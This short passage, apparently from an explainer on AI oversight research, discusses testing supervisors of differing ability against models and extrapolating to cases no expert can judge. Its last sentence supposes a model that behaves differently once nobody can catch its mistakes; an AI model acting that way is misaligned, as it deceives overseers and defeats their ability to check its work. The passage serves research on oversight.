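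Even a very large experiment would cover only cases that the experts could judge. To learn about harder cases, researchers could repeat it with supervisors of different ability, such as schoolchildren, university students and professionals. They could use the results from smaller gaps in ability between supervisor and model to predict the results for larger gaps, then test those predictions. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether such predictions can hold across very large gaps. If they did, developers would have some reason to trust a prediction about a model that no expert can judge. The prediction could still fail if the model behaved differently once nobody could catch its mistakes.
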